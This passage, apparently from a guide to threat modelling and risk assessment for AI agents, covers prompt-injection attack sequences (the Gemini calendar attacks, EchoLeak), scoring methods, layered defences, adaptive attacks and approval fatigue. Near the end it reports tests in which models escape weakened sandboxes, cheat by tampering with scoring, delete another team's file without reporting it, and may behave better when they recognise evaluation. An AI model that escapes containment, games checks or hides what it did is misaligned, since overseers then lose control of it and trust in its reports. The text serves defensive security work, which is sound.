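The assessment found seven assets and nine harmful outcomes, eight of them high-impact. It covered four threat sources: a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider and accidents. Van hamme and colleagues worked through three of the outcomes in detail.

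| Outcome | Threat source | Default score | With sandboxing | With controls aimed at the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of customer records | Malicious customer | 9 | 9 | 3, with a list of permitted email recipients and cleaning of the agent's output |
| Disruption of the platform by heavy database queries | Competitor | 9 | 9 | 3, with limits on queries |
| Corruption of booking records | Accident | 6 | 6 | 3, with read-only access to the database |

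Sandboxing alone lowers none of the three scores. It cuts off the network for commands that run inside the sandbox, but the messaging tool runs outside it, so the agent can still email the customer records to somebody or put them in a web address that Telegram loads automatically. In the other two cases, the agent needs database access to do its job, and the sandbox leaves that access in place.

The other controls lower the risk score as far as the scale allows, because an outcome with a high impact can't score below 3, however unlikely it becomes. These controls limit what an injected instruction can achieve, but the chance of a successful prompt injection is still rated high because the agent's job is to read customers' email.

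In the accidental case, the developer asks the agent to cancel old unpaid bookings, and the agent cancels all the old bookings, including the paid ones. Read-only access would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from cancelling any bookings. The score therefore falls partly because the agent has lost a function, which makes this the weakest case. Van hamme and colleagues also suggest having a person confirm each change before it takes effect, which would keep the function, but they don't score that option.

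The score of 6 is also questionable. It is based on a high impact, but the paper's own impact matrix rates accidental corruption of the database as moderate. The method gives each outcome the worst impact found for any threat source, so the accident gets the rating for a deliberate attack. With a moderate impact, the accident would score 4 by default and 2 with read-only access.

### Starting from harm or from threats

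CSA's 2021 method lists threats for each component and follows them towards an asset, while MATRA works in the other direction. NIST describes both approaches, along with a third that starts from known weaknesses. It notes that all three use the same risk factors, but the starting point can bias the results and cause an assessor to miss some risks.

Starting from harm keeps the work manageable, because nobody spends time on attacks that would do little harm. It also lets people contribute who know the business but not the technology. The booking platform's developer can say what a day without payments would cost, even if they have never heard of prompt injection. But the assessment covers only the harms that somebody thought to name. The owner of the email assistant might list the contracts and forget that the assistant's replies could reveal who is on holiday.

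An analyst who starts from threats is more likely to notice an unusual capability, such as a memory that strangers can write to, before knowing what harm it could do. NIST recommends adding a second starting point to make the analysis more rigorous. A small company could do this by building trees for the three or four worst harms, then checking whether any threat on the component list is missing from all of them.

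### Fourteen attacks on Gemini

A team that has demonstrated its attacks should be better able to rate their risk. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) demonstrated 14 attack scenarios against Google's Gemini-based assistants, using their own accounts. The attacks began with an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document, and usually took effect when the user asked the assistant an ordinary question. The outcomes ranged from sending spam to stealing email, streaming live video of the user and opening windows in the user's home.

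The team adapted a risk assessment standard from the car industry. The impact of an attack is the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects on the user. For example, a loss of more than $10,000 or the theft of private email is critical. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher number means an easier attack. The scores cover equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time and how much the user has to do.

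The study rated nearly all the attacks as very likely, because a moderately skilled person with a laptop could carry them out at any time. It rated four risks as critical, two as very high, four as high, three as medium and one as low. Nassi and colleagues say that 73% were high or worse, but ten out of 14 is 71%. Counting the two demonstrated versions of the video attack separately would give 11 out of 15, which is 73%.

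They then assumed that Google would install defences such as isolating the assistant's component agents from each other and asking the user to confirm actions that involve outside data. They judged that an attacker would need AI expertise, a cluster of specialised processors, inside knowledge of the defences and months of work to get past them. The likelihood of every attack fell to "unlikely". Six risks became medium, four low and four very low.

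These lower ratings depend on a narrow margin. The six new scores are 1, 1, 3, 0, 0 and 2, which average 1.17, and the upper limit for "unlikely" is 1.2. If one score were a point higher, for example because the attacker needed a few weeks of preparation instead of several months, the average would be 1.33, the attacks would be "moderately likely", and all six medium risks would become high.

Nassi and colleagues based this reassessment on their judgement of what an attacker would need, without testing the defences. After they reported the attacks, Google deployed defences that it says it validated through extensive internal testing. But Google's defences, which include classifiers for prompt injection and stricter handling of links, differ from the set that the team rated. A Gemini user therefore can't tell from the team's numbers how much risk remains.

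Their likelihood score also measures how easy an attack is, and they use "practicality" as another name for it. An easy attack that nobody attempts would still count as very likely.

### Multiplying grades

In their 2025 study, *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu used MAESTRO's layers to identify ten threats to an agent that monitors a computer network for problems. The study is unrelated to CSA's addendum of the same title. The researchers graded each threat from 1 to 3 for likelihood, impact and exploitability (how easily an attacker could carry it out), then multiplied the three grades to get its risk score.

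Resource exhaustion, or overloading the agent with data, received the maximum score of 27. Three threats scored 18, four scored 12 and two scored 9. To check the top threat, Zambare and colleagues replayed traffic from a denial-of-service attack at 10,000 packets per second. The agent's updates slowed markedly, but the paper is inconsistent about how much, reporting in one place that the interval between updates grew about 13 times and in another that it rose to as much as 13 seconds. Either result shows that the attack works, but not that it deserves a higher score than the other threats.

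A common objection to such scores is that the grades are ordinal, which means that they give only an order. Counting "high" as 3 and "medium" as 2 implies that high is one and a half times as bad, but the grades establish only that it is worse. Counting "high" as 5 would be just as reasonable and would change some of the study's rankings.

| Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Exploitability | Published score | Score if high counts as 5 |
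|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource exhaustion | High | High | High | 27 | 125 |
| Manipulation of the model's reasoning | High | High | Medium | 18 | 50 |
| Manipulation of behaviour through inputs | High | Medium | Medium | 12 | 20 |
| Manipulation of the agent's goals | High | High | Low | 9 | 25 |

The last two threats change places although nobody has changed a judgement about either. The objection applies only to the order of the threats that scored 12 and 9, which depends on the numbers assigned to the grades. Resource exhaustion stays first and the three threats that scored 18 stay next for any positive numbers that increase with the grade. An owner could fix the top four with some confidence and treat the other six as tied.

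Another problem with the formula is that likelihood and exploitability overlap. An attack that is easy to carry out is more likely to happen, so the score may count ease of attack twice. NIST avoids this by treating ease of attack as part of likelihood.

OWASP is developing a more elaborate score, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). It builds on CVSS, the standard system for rating the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. According to the security company Spektion, AIVSS combines the CVSS 4.0 base score for the flaw itself with an Agentic AI Risk Score, which reflects features of the agent that could make the flaw worse. It also includes a threat multiplier and a mitigation factor, which adjusts for the controls in place.

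The agentic score uses ten "risk amplification factors". AI Era's *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* mentions two of them: whether the flaw appears inconsistently and whether a compromised agent can change its own instructions or memory. It dates version 0.8 to March 2026, and Spektion describes that version as current in mid-2026. OWASP's document includes a caveat about ordinal scales, so its developers know about the objection.

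AIVSS could help a company decide which known flaws to repair first. It is less suited to rating an attack sequence, because it starts from the severity of an individual flaw, and a dangerous combination of permitted features may contain no flaw with a CVSS score.

### Whether a risk matrix ranks risks correctly

A lookup table such as NIST's avoids multiplying grades, but it has other problems. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a matrix can give very different risks the same rating, and can even rate the smaller of two risks higher.

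This can happen with NIST's tables. Their moderate grade for likelihood runs from 21 to 79 on a scale of 100. Suppose an owner reads these figures as percentages and sets the line between high and very high impact at a loss of $100,000. An event with a 75% chance of costing $90,000 then gets a moderate risk rating, while an event with a 25% chance of costing $110,000 gets a high one. The expected loss is $67,500 from the first event and $27,500 from the second.

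Cox found that risk matrices do worst when frequent events tend to be mild and severe events tend to be rare. In that case they can perform worse than choosing at random. Many risks of an email assistant probably follow this pattern. The assistant might send clumsy replies every week but leak a contract perhaps once in several years.

The usual defence of matrices is that ranking needs less precision than prediction. An owner deciding whether to fix the leak of contracts or the clumsy replies doesn't need to know whether the leak has a 3% or a 6% chance if it ranks higher either way. NIST similarly says that on its 100-point scale, the difference between 70 and 71 means little, while the difference between 36 and 70 means a lot. Van hamme and colleagues chose coarse grades partly so that nobody would read too much into them, and they record a grade for every branch so that others can challenge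 it.

This is a good answer to the objection that the inputs are imprecise, but it only partly answers Cox's objection that the ranking itself can be wrong. It works for risks that are far apart in the matrix. For risks in neighbouring cells, the owner should compare rough estimates of the actual probabilities and losses, which takes a few minutes and would have caught the error in the example above. To decide whether a control is worth its price, the owner also needs an estimate of how much loss it would prevent, which a ranking doesn't provide.

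### Measured rates of prompt injection

Experts supplied the likelihoods in all of these ratings. Researchers have now measured how often models follow planted instructions, which is one step in the sequence, and Van hamme and colleagues suggest using such results to improve their estimates.

An early government test showed how much such a measurement depends on the attacker. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, tested an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. After red teamers developed new attacks for this model, the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. An owner who relied on the first figure would have underestimated the chance of a successful attack by a factor of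 about seven.

When the institute repeated its attacks across a set of harmful tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. The attack evidently failed almost every time on some tasks, so the formula for independent attempts greatly overstated the benefit of repeating it.

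*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. Around 8,600 attempts succeeded, or about 3%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates aren't comparable with the institute's much higher ones, because the competition counted every failed draft by every participant, while the institute reported the results of attacks that its red team had already refined.

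Developers publish their own figures in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, attack success rates varied widely by setting. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, an attacker succeeded on 17.8% of first attempts and had succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases after 200 attempts. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. In a set of coding tasks, no attack succeeded even after 200 attempts. An assessor could therefore justify a high risk rating for the model in one product and a low one in another.

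For the email assistant, the most useful figure would come from a test with the same model, tools and safeguards, and an attacker who could try repeatedly. A published rate from a different setting is better than nothing, as long as the owner records where it came from and treats it as a rough guide. It also covers only one step, so the owner still has to estimate how likely the assistant is to find a contract and how likely the user is to approve the message.

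### Attempts that nobody counts

None of these tests measures how often anyone attacks a real assistant. NIST's procedure requires that number at the start, and nobody has it for most agents. Attacks are hard to count because a successful one may leave no obvious trace, as with EchoLeak, and a failed one may look like an odd email that the assistant summarised badly.

One of NIST's alternative rules avoids the problem by having the assessor assume that somebody will attempt any attack that could do harm, and rate only the chance that it succeeds. This is reasonable for an assistant that reads mail from the public, because sending a malicious message takes almost no effort. It is too pessimistic for an agent that reads only documents from a dozen colleagues. Applying the rule to both would hide one of the main differences between them, which is how likely someone is to attempt an attack.

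The owner can also log messages in the assistant's traffic that appear to contain instructions for the model. This would give a minimum number of attempts, since it would miss the well-disguised ones. Accidents are easier to count because nobody is trying to hide them. A few months of user corrections may be enough to measure how often messages go to the wrong recipient instead of guessing.

Even a good count of attacks can go out of date quickly because attackers, unlike storms, adapt to defences. For example, an attacker who can no longer get contracts out by email may try calendar invitations. NIST calls this threat shifting and asks assessors to consider it when they rate the chance of an attempt. After adding a control, the owner therefore needs to re-rate both the sequence it blocks and those an attacker might switch to.

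## Choosing layers of defence from attack sequences

Once the owner knows which attack sequences matter most, they can use the steps in each one to find where a control could act. Some controls keep an attack from starting, such as the email assistant's mail filter. Others interrupt it between entry and harm, such as the approval step for new addresses. A third group limits the damage after an attacker has taken over the agent, such as restrictions on the agent's access to old correspondence.

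Controls at different stages also cover different groups of sequences. The mail filter helps against every attack that arrives by email, including one that plants a false note in memory. The approval step helps whatever the cause, but only when the harm involves sending a message. If the owner writes the serious sequences side by side and marks the controls on each, the sequences with only one control are easy to see.

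### Why the entrance is not enough

Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) for organisations that build, buy or run agents. In one of their scenarios, a company uses an agent to sort customer support tickets and look up account information. The company connects a scheduling component from an outside supplier without properly reviewing its privileges, and an attacker compromises the component. The table below matches each step of the scenario with a control from the agencies' recommendations.

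| Step in the attack | Control that acts there |
|---|---|
| The attacker compromises the scheduling component | Verify outside components and review their privileges before connecting them |
| The agent relies on permission decisions made earlier | Check authorisation again for every request |
| The attacker uses sensitive account-management functions | Give the agent only the functions its task needs |
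| The attacker moves to the agents that handle billing and refunds | Keep agents in separate environments |
| The attacker reaches private data and manipulates payments | Require a person's approval for high-impact actions |

A company that recorded only first steps would list this attack as "compromised scheduling component" and respond by vetting suppliers more carefully. The agencies' procurement scenario also starts with a compromised component, a low-risk tool through which the attacker inherits an agent's power to approve payments. The attack on the email assistant starts with a message. A company working from these three first steps would add two vetting procedures and a mail filter. It would have no reason to review old permission decisions or the procurement agent's access to financial systems, even though these made the attacks serious.

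Some harmful sequences involve no malicious message for a filter to catch. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (August 2026) described one such case, in which a user asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal. A booking system that enforced its own time limit and refused changes to other customers' records would have stopped both actions, whatever the assistant was trying to do.

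### The main controls

The most direct protection against planted instructions is to keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that decides what to do. Taint tracing shows which flows need this separation. ASD's ACSC recommends splitting duties between roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". In the email assistant, the reader could open a stranger's message and pass on only the sender, a date and a category from a fixed list. The actuator would have the calendar and send tools but would never receive the message. This works well for scheduling, but not for answering an unusual question, where a useful answer depends on the text itself. A weaker protection is to tell the model to prioritise the operator's instructions over anything in the mail, but the model may still follow the planted instructions.

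Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs. The agencies cite an email assistant with write access to any inbox as an example of too much access. A credential that expires when the job is done also limits access. In another of their scenarios, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent can write to the whole file system, so it deletes the logs. A filter that looks for suspicious text might pass this request because it reads like routine maintenance, but an agent without permission to change the logs couldn't delete them.

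Isolation limits how far a compromised agent can reach, for example by putting agents on separate networks or running their code in a sandbox. It affects only attacks that use the routes it closes, so sandboxing alone lowered none of the scores in MATRA's booking platform assessment.

Input checks look for malicious instructions in messages, web pages and tool results. Output checks examine what the agent is about to send or do. ASD's ACSC expects strong input controls to only partially reduce many common risks. Output checks are more dependable when they apply an exact rule. For example, software can check a recipient against a list of known addresses without understanding the message, but deciding whether an attachment is confidential takes judgement.

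Human approval is most useful for actions with severe or hard-to-reverse effects. The agencies want designers or operators to decide which actions need it. If the agent made that decision, an attacker who controlled the agent could make it skip the approval request.

Monitoring limits harm only if a person or an automated system responds in time. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's teams had noticed the agents' messages, but this didn't prevent the attack. ASD's ACSC recommends rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Attackers can also deceive monitors. In the procurement scenario, the attacker acts under the agent's trusted identity, so the audit logs look legitimate and detection takes longer. The agencies therefore recommend several independent monitoring systems and logs that the agent can't write to.

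*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, covers the later stages at greater length. US agencies have used "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence since an executive order in September 2026. The document is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, and it deals with agents that break their operator's controls without instructions from the operator or an attacker. Eight of its ten voluntary practices are about detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting an incident. One is to validate and secure the monitors. Another is to verify and strengthen containment before letting the agents resume work, because restarting them in the same environment could repeat the incident.

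Permissions, network barriers and address lists are rules that ordinary software can enforce even when the model has been completely fooled. Filters, model-based monitors and human approval depend on correct judgements about the content. The rules are more predictable but blunter, and each usually removes something the agent could otherwise do. They also can't prevent harm through permitted actions, such as sending the intended client a wrong answer. In a 2025 discussion paper with the research organisation FAR.AI, CSA similarly called conventional controls necessary but not sufficient for agents.

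The official US catalogue of security controls for AI is unfinished. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is NIST's project to adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI. In October 2026, the overlays for single agents and for groups of agents were still proposals, and NIST had released only an outline for predictive AI. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and the corresponding mitigations, with comments open until 18 December. OWASP's guide for builders and defenders, *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, came out on 10 November and covers the whole life of an agent, from architecture and access controls to protection while it runs.

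ASD's ACSC and its partners list dozens of practices without ranking them, and few companies could adopt them all at once. A company can decide which to adopt first by identifying the steps in the most serious attack sequences that no control currently addresses.

### A web development system that a company buys

CSA's June 2026 addendum on agents includes a case study of a web application development system. Suppose a small retailer buys a hosted service like this for its online shop. The staff describe a feature, and the vendor's agents plan, code, test and publish it. While writing the code, the agents read documentation on the open web and download packages, which are ready-made software from other developers. The retailer controls the repository of finished code, the live web server and the customer database.

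| Risk | Control | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions on a web page mislead the agent that writes code | Separate reading from decisions, and check incoming text | The vendor |
| A harmful or faulty package gets into the shop | Allow only approved packages, and scan them before release | The retailer, where the code reaches its own systems |
| An agent reaches customers' personal data | Test with invented records, and give the agents no access to the live database | The retailer |
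| The agents publish a damaging change | Approve each release, and keep backups that the agents can't alter | The retailer |
| An agent misbehaves inside the service | Monitor the agents' internal steps | The vendor |

The retailer can do the most near the end of the sequence, because it can't see whether the vendor keeps web pages from steering the agent, and it can't change the model. ASD's ACSC covers separating agents in its secure design advice, which is mainly for developers, though it suggests that buyers consult it when choosing a product. After the purchase, the retailer is safest assuming that any code from the service could be harmful.

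That assumption suggests adding a defence between finished code and the live shop. An earlier OWASP guide recommended scanning packages for vulnerabilities and making rigorous checks in the automated process that tests and publishes code, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Launches Agentic AI Security Guidance*. Scans are good at finding known flaws but may miss new malicious code, so the retailer can also restrict the live shop's access to the database, letting a page fetch the logged-in customer's order but not export everybody's orders.

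Using invented records for testing is probably the best value of the defences in the table. It costs little and prevents the agents from exposing real customers' data during development. Release approval is a weaker defence than it looks if nobody on the staff can read code, because the person approving a release can confirm only that the new feature looks right on the screen. The retailer could pay an outside developer to review only the changes that affect payments or customer data.

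The contract can require the vendor to separate its agents, monitor them and announce model changes. It gives the retailer a legal claim if the vendor breaks these promises, but it doesn't stop the attack, and the retailer may not learn about a breach for months. The risk assessment should therefore give little credit to controls the retailer knows about only from the contract. Test results from the vendor or a review by an independent specialist would justify more credit.

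### Whether more layers mean more safety

ASD's ACSC recommends "multiple, overlapping layers of security controls". The usual argument for this is arithmetical. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, 0.1% of attacks get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Far more attacks get past all three layers if the layers share a weakness. Suppose all three fail together on 5% of attacks. Each layer misses 10% of attacks in total, so each also misses another 5%. If these other misses are independent of one another, about 5.01% of attacks get past all three layers. The table shows what happens to 1,000 attacks.

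| | Get past the first layer | Get past the second | Get past the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| All three fail together on 5% | 100 | 53 | 50 |

Testing the layers separately would give the same result in both cases, because each layer misses 100 of the 1,000 attacks on its own. But when the layers share a weakness, the second stops only 47 of the 100 attacks that reach it, and the third stops about three of the remaining 53. If an owner knows only that each layer misses 10% of attacks, the combined miss rate could be anywhere from 0% to 10%.

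A fourth layer with the same weakness would still let 50 attacks through. A much less effective layer that misses half the attacks reaching it, but fails for unrelated reasons, would reduce the number to 25. When choosing an extra layer, what would make it fail therefore matters as well as how often it fails. A useful test is to run the attacks that got past the existing layers against the new one.

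An agent's layers of defence can easily share a weakness. If the same model writes an email and checks it, a message that misleads the model during writing may also mislead it during checking. ASD's ACSC suggests having a second agent validate tasks and redundant agents check each other's outputs, but both measures will add less if all the agents run on one model. A human reviewer who reads only the agent's summary may also miss an error, because the summary may repeat it. If ordinary software enforces an address list, its failures are more likely to be independent of the model's, because the wording of a message doesn't change which addresses the software blocks.

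Even dissimilar controls can fail together when an attacker works on them one at a time. EchoLeak, for example, got past three different safeguards with a single email. Assuming that failures are independent is reasonable for accidents with unrelated causes, such as a power cut and a typing error, but much harder to justify when an attacker is looking for an input that every layer accepts.

Extra layers also add risks. The agencies point out that every component of an agentic system widens its attack surface, and a model that screens untrusted mail is one more model a stranger can manipulate. People may also take less care because they assume the filter has caught anything bad. Layers are still useful, because an owner who relies on one control has no protection if it fails. But a company with three text filters might gain more from removing an unnecessary permission than from buying a fourth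 filter.

### Attackers who adapt to a defence

This arithmetic requires a miss rate for each layer, and published rates are often far too low. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. They argue that developers usually test a defence with a fixed set of old attacks, or with automated attacks not adapted to it.

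"The Attacker Moves Second" tested defences against an attacker who adapts to the defence and has plenty of computing power. The attacks came from three kinds of automated search and a competition with more than 500 human participants. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for the majority of those tested.

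If a layer's miss rate can rise from nearly 0% to above 90% when the attacker adapts, multiplying the original miss rates of three such layers gives a meaningless number. The owner needs results from someone who tried hard to defeat each layer.

Nasr and colleagues tested each defence in isolation, so they didn't measure how well defences work in combination. An attacker facing several layers has to get past all of them with the same input and may not find out which one blocked a failed attempt. The attacker in the study was also stronger than most people who would write to an ordinary company's email assistant. The team set out to find whether each defence could be broken and did not try to measure how much effort that takes. The effort matters to an owner whose likely attackers will soon give up.

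Some later results are more encouraging. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted repeated attacks in Anthropic's coding tests, but it did much worse when it operated a computer through its screen, even with safeguards. An owner whose agent resembles the coding setup has some reason to rely on the model's own resistance. For an agent that works through a screen, it seems wiser to assume that a persistent attacker will eventually control the model, and to put most effort into permissions and isolation.

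The twelve defences are all meant to stop attacks from manipulating a model. If the email assistant has no tool for sending attachments, a stranger can't make it send one, however cleverly they phrase the request, unless another tool can be used to send it.

### Approval fatigue

Human approval as a final layer lets a person notice things that no rule covers, but people get tired of approving harmless requests. The usual response to a weak filter is to ask the user more often, which makes this fatigue worse.

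Suppose the email assistant asks for approval 40 times a day and one request in 2,000 is harmful. The user will see a harmful request about once every 50 working days, after approving roughly 2,000 others. At ten seconds each, the requests take nearly seven minutes a day. For weeks, the user will have lost nothing by clicking "approve" without reading, so they probably won't read the harmful request as carefully as they read the first one.

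The company could instead ask the user to approve only messages that send an attachment to a new address. If there are two of these a day, the user sees about 100 requests in the same 50 days, and one of them is the harmful one if it belongs to this group. Any harmful message outside the group goes out without review, so the company needs the attack sequences to decide which actions should require approval.

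ASD's ACSC recommends classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. For moderate stakes it suggests approval by several agents, and for high stakes it adds a human decision. This saves people's attention for the cases that matter most, although agents built on the same model may all approve the same bad request. The agencies also warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and a person who has to approve a hundred steps an hour will not examine most of them closely.

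The approval screen is also more useful if software fills in the actual recipient and the name of the attached file, because these are harder for a manipulated model to misrepresent than a summary it writes itself. "Send the Henderson contract to an address you have never used?" gives the user specific details to check, unlike "Complete the requested follow-up?"

Few companies know how often their users approve harmful requests, because such requests are rare and nobody counts the ones that get through. A company could find out by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that the user ought to refuse, as many companies do with fake phishing emails. If users approve 60% of the tests, the risk assessment should treat the approval step as a layer that misses at least 60% of attacks. The true figure may be higher, since a real attacker would try to make the request look ordinary.

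### Accepting the risk that remains

After choosing the controls, the owner rates each sequence again. The retailer might find that a new kind of malicious package could still pass the scan and collect orders as customers log in until somebody notices. Someone then has to decide whether the shop can operate with that risk.

Someone accountable for the loss should make that decision. Developers have an obvious reason to accept the residual risk of their own projects, and the vendor won't suffer most of the damage. ASD's ACSC tells organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership for agents in their policies. For the retailer, that person is probably the director. In a larger company, it might be the head of the department that uses the agent. The security team would explain the risk but not accept it on the department's behalf.

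The usual record is a risk register, a list of risks with the decisions made about them. An entry for the email assistant could name the sequence in which a stranger obtains private mail, give its rating before and after the controls, and state the assumptions behind the second rating, such as that users refuse most bad requests. The entry should also record who accepted the risk and when. If an assumption later proves false, people can see which decision depended on it.

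*Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft NIST publication, recommends using risk registers to report technology risks from individual systems to the senior leaders who oversee the whole organisation. This is particularly useful for agents. For example, ten departments might each reasonably accept a small risk from the same email assistant, but one flaw in the vendor's product could expose all ten departments' mailboxes on the same day, and no single department's register would show the combined risk.

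When the remaining risk is too high and no affordable control reduces it, the owner can remove the capability that causes it. The email assistant could draft replies but not send them, and the retailer's own developer could publish the code. The owner could also use ordinary software for the task, or stop doing it altogether, an option that ASD's ACSC raises for repetitive work of little value.

The allied agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices mature. Taken literally, this advice rules out an assistant that can open confidential contracts. IMDA is less restrictive and asks organisations to judge whether the residual risk is tolerable. If an owner still connects the assistant to the contracts, the register should explain why they accepted a risk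 that six cyber security agencies advised against.

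## Why and when a threat model must be updated

An entry in the risk register is accurate, at best, on the day somebody writes it. CSA and IMDA both tell owners to update the threat model regularly, and the case for doing so has three premises:

1. A risk rating depends on the system, on the possible threat sources, and on what the owner knows about both.
2. The system, the threat sources and the owner's knowledge all change.
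3. They change faster for an agent than for ordinary software, because vendors replace models, developers add tools and memory accumulates.

If all three hold, a risk rating has a limited life, and an agent's rating has a shorter one than a web server's.

The first premise is hard to dispute, since an assessor can rate only what somebody has noticed. The other two need evidence. A change matters here only if it is large enough to alter a rating. Ordinary software also changes constantly. A web browser, for example, may get several updates in a month, and nobody redraws its threat model for each one.

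### How an agent changes

Anthropic offers its most capable model to the public as Fable and to vetted organisations, with looser safeguards, as Mythos. It released version 5 on 9 June 2026 and version 5.1 on 1 September, then announced version 5.2 on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). An email assistant that always ran on the newest version would have used three models in five months.

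The model is updated less often than a browser, but each update replaces more. When a developer repairs the calendar tool, a colleague can read the changed lines and work out which parts of the map they affect. A new model replaces every judgement the assistant makes, and because nobody can read the differences between two models that way, the owner has to find them by testing.

A tool can change without any action by the company that uses it. A company can inspect a tool that runs on its own computers and pin the version. But as Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out, the operator of a remote tool can change what it does at any time after the company has approved it. The data-flow diagram would not show this change.

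An agent's memory can change even when nobody releases a new version. Anthropic expects the share of an agent's context that persists between sessions to keep growing, and the agent reloads any injection stored there each time it starts. An assistant that passed its tests with an empty memory in January may have thousands of notes by June, some drawn from strangers' messages.

Developers also change an agent's architecture for reasons unrelated to security. Anthropic's desktop agent, Cowork, originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the user's real one. If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent loop, in which the model plans and calls tools, out of the virtual machine and left code execution inside. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still restricts the files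 and networks that code can reach. Even so, a diagram of the original design would now show the agent loop on the wrong side of a trust boundary.

So the third premise is true, but "faster" is slightly misleading, because the number of updates matters less than the fact that an agent's behaviour can change substantially while its diagram stays the same.

### What a new model does to the likelihoods

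Anthropic has tested successive models in deliberately weakened sandboxes. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in one test of more than 1,800 scenarios, Mythos 5 used material from outside the sandbox, such as credentials or files, 39% of the time. Mythos 5.2, which is five months newer, did so 3.1% of the time. If an assessor read these percentages as points on NIST's 100-point likelihood scale, replacing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.2 would lower the event's likelihood from moderate to very low.

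Neither figure measures the risk of a real deployment, because every test scenario contains a way out and a real sandbox may not. Suppose an agent does 50,000 tasks a year and one in 1,000 offers a useful way out. At the two measured rates, Mythos 5 would take about 20 of the 50 opportunities and Mythos 5.2 would take one or two. If only one task in 100,000 offered a way out, even Mythos 5 would probably take none that year. The test does not estimate how often such opportunities arise or how much harm would follow.

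The result also depends on what counts as an event. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a separate test in which the agent gets a routine task and something outside the sandbox would help to finish it. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. But Faisal reports that these models used what they found in a way no reasonable reading of the task allowed in only 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5. A hospital that must not let an agent look at patients' files should use the rate at which the newer models reached outside, while a company worried only about damage might use the rate at which they misused what they found.

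Newer models may also do better partly because they recognise tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had also found worrying behaviour in Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they are aware of being evaluated. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that such awareness shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Those transcripts come from a different test, so they can't show how much of the fall from 39% to 3.1% is real. An owner can expect some improvement in practice but can't count on a twelvefold one.

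Models from different developers also differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the AI security company Gray Swan, lists the share of runs in which an agent cheated for each of 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent that had to free space in a shared store of software files deleted a large file that another team was still using and never reported the deletion.

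OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A company could therefore switch models without changing vendors and get an agent that cheats about eight times as often in these tests.

These rates don't measure deployment risk either. The average gives every scenario equal weight, so gaming a score counts as much as deleting a colleague's work. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, which makes the results more trustworthy but prevents an agent's owner from checking how many scenarios resemble the agent's work. The rates are best used as a warning that the old likelihood estimates may not apply to a new model.

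Replacing a model can also make some threats more likely and others less likely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the new model was less likely than earlier ones to ignore explicit constraints, but somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept unverified claims of authorisation. After a switch from Opus 5, the email assistant might keep to its limits better but be more easily fooled by a message saying that the finance director has approved a request. The owner would have to rate the two events separately, because a single score for "the model" would hide the change.

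### Attackers get better at attacking the same system

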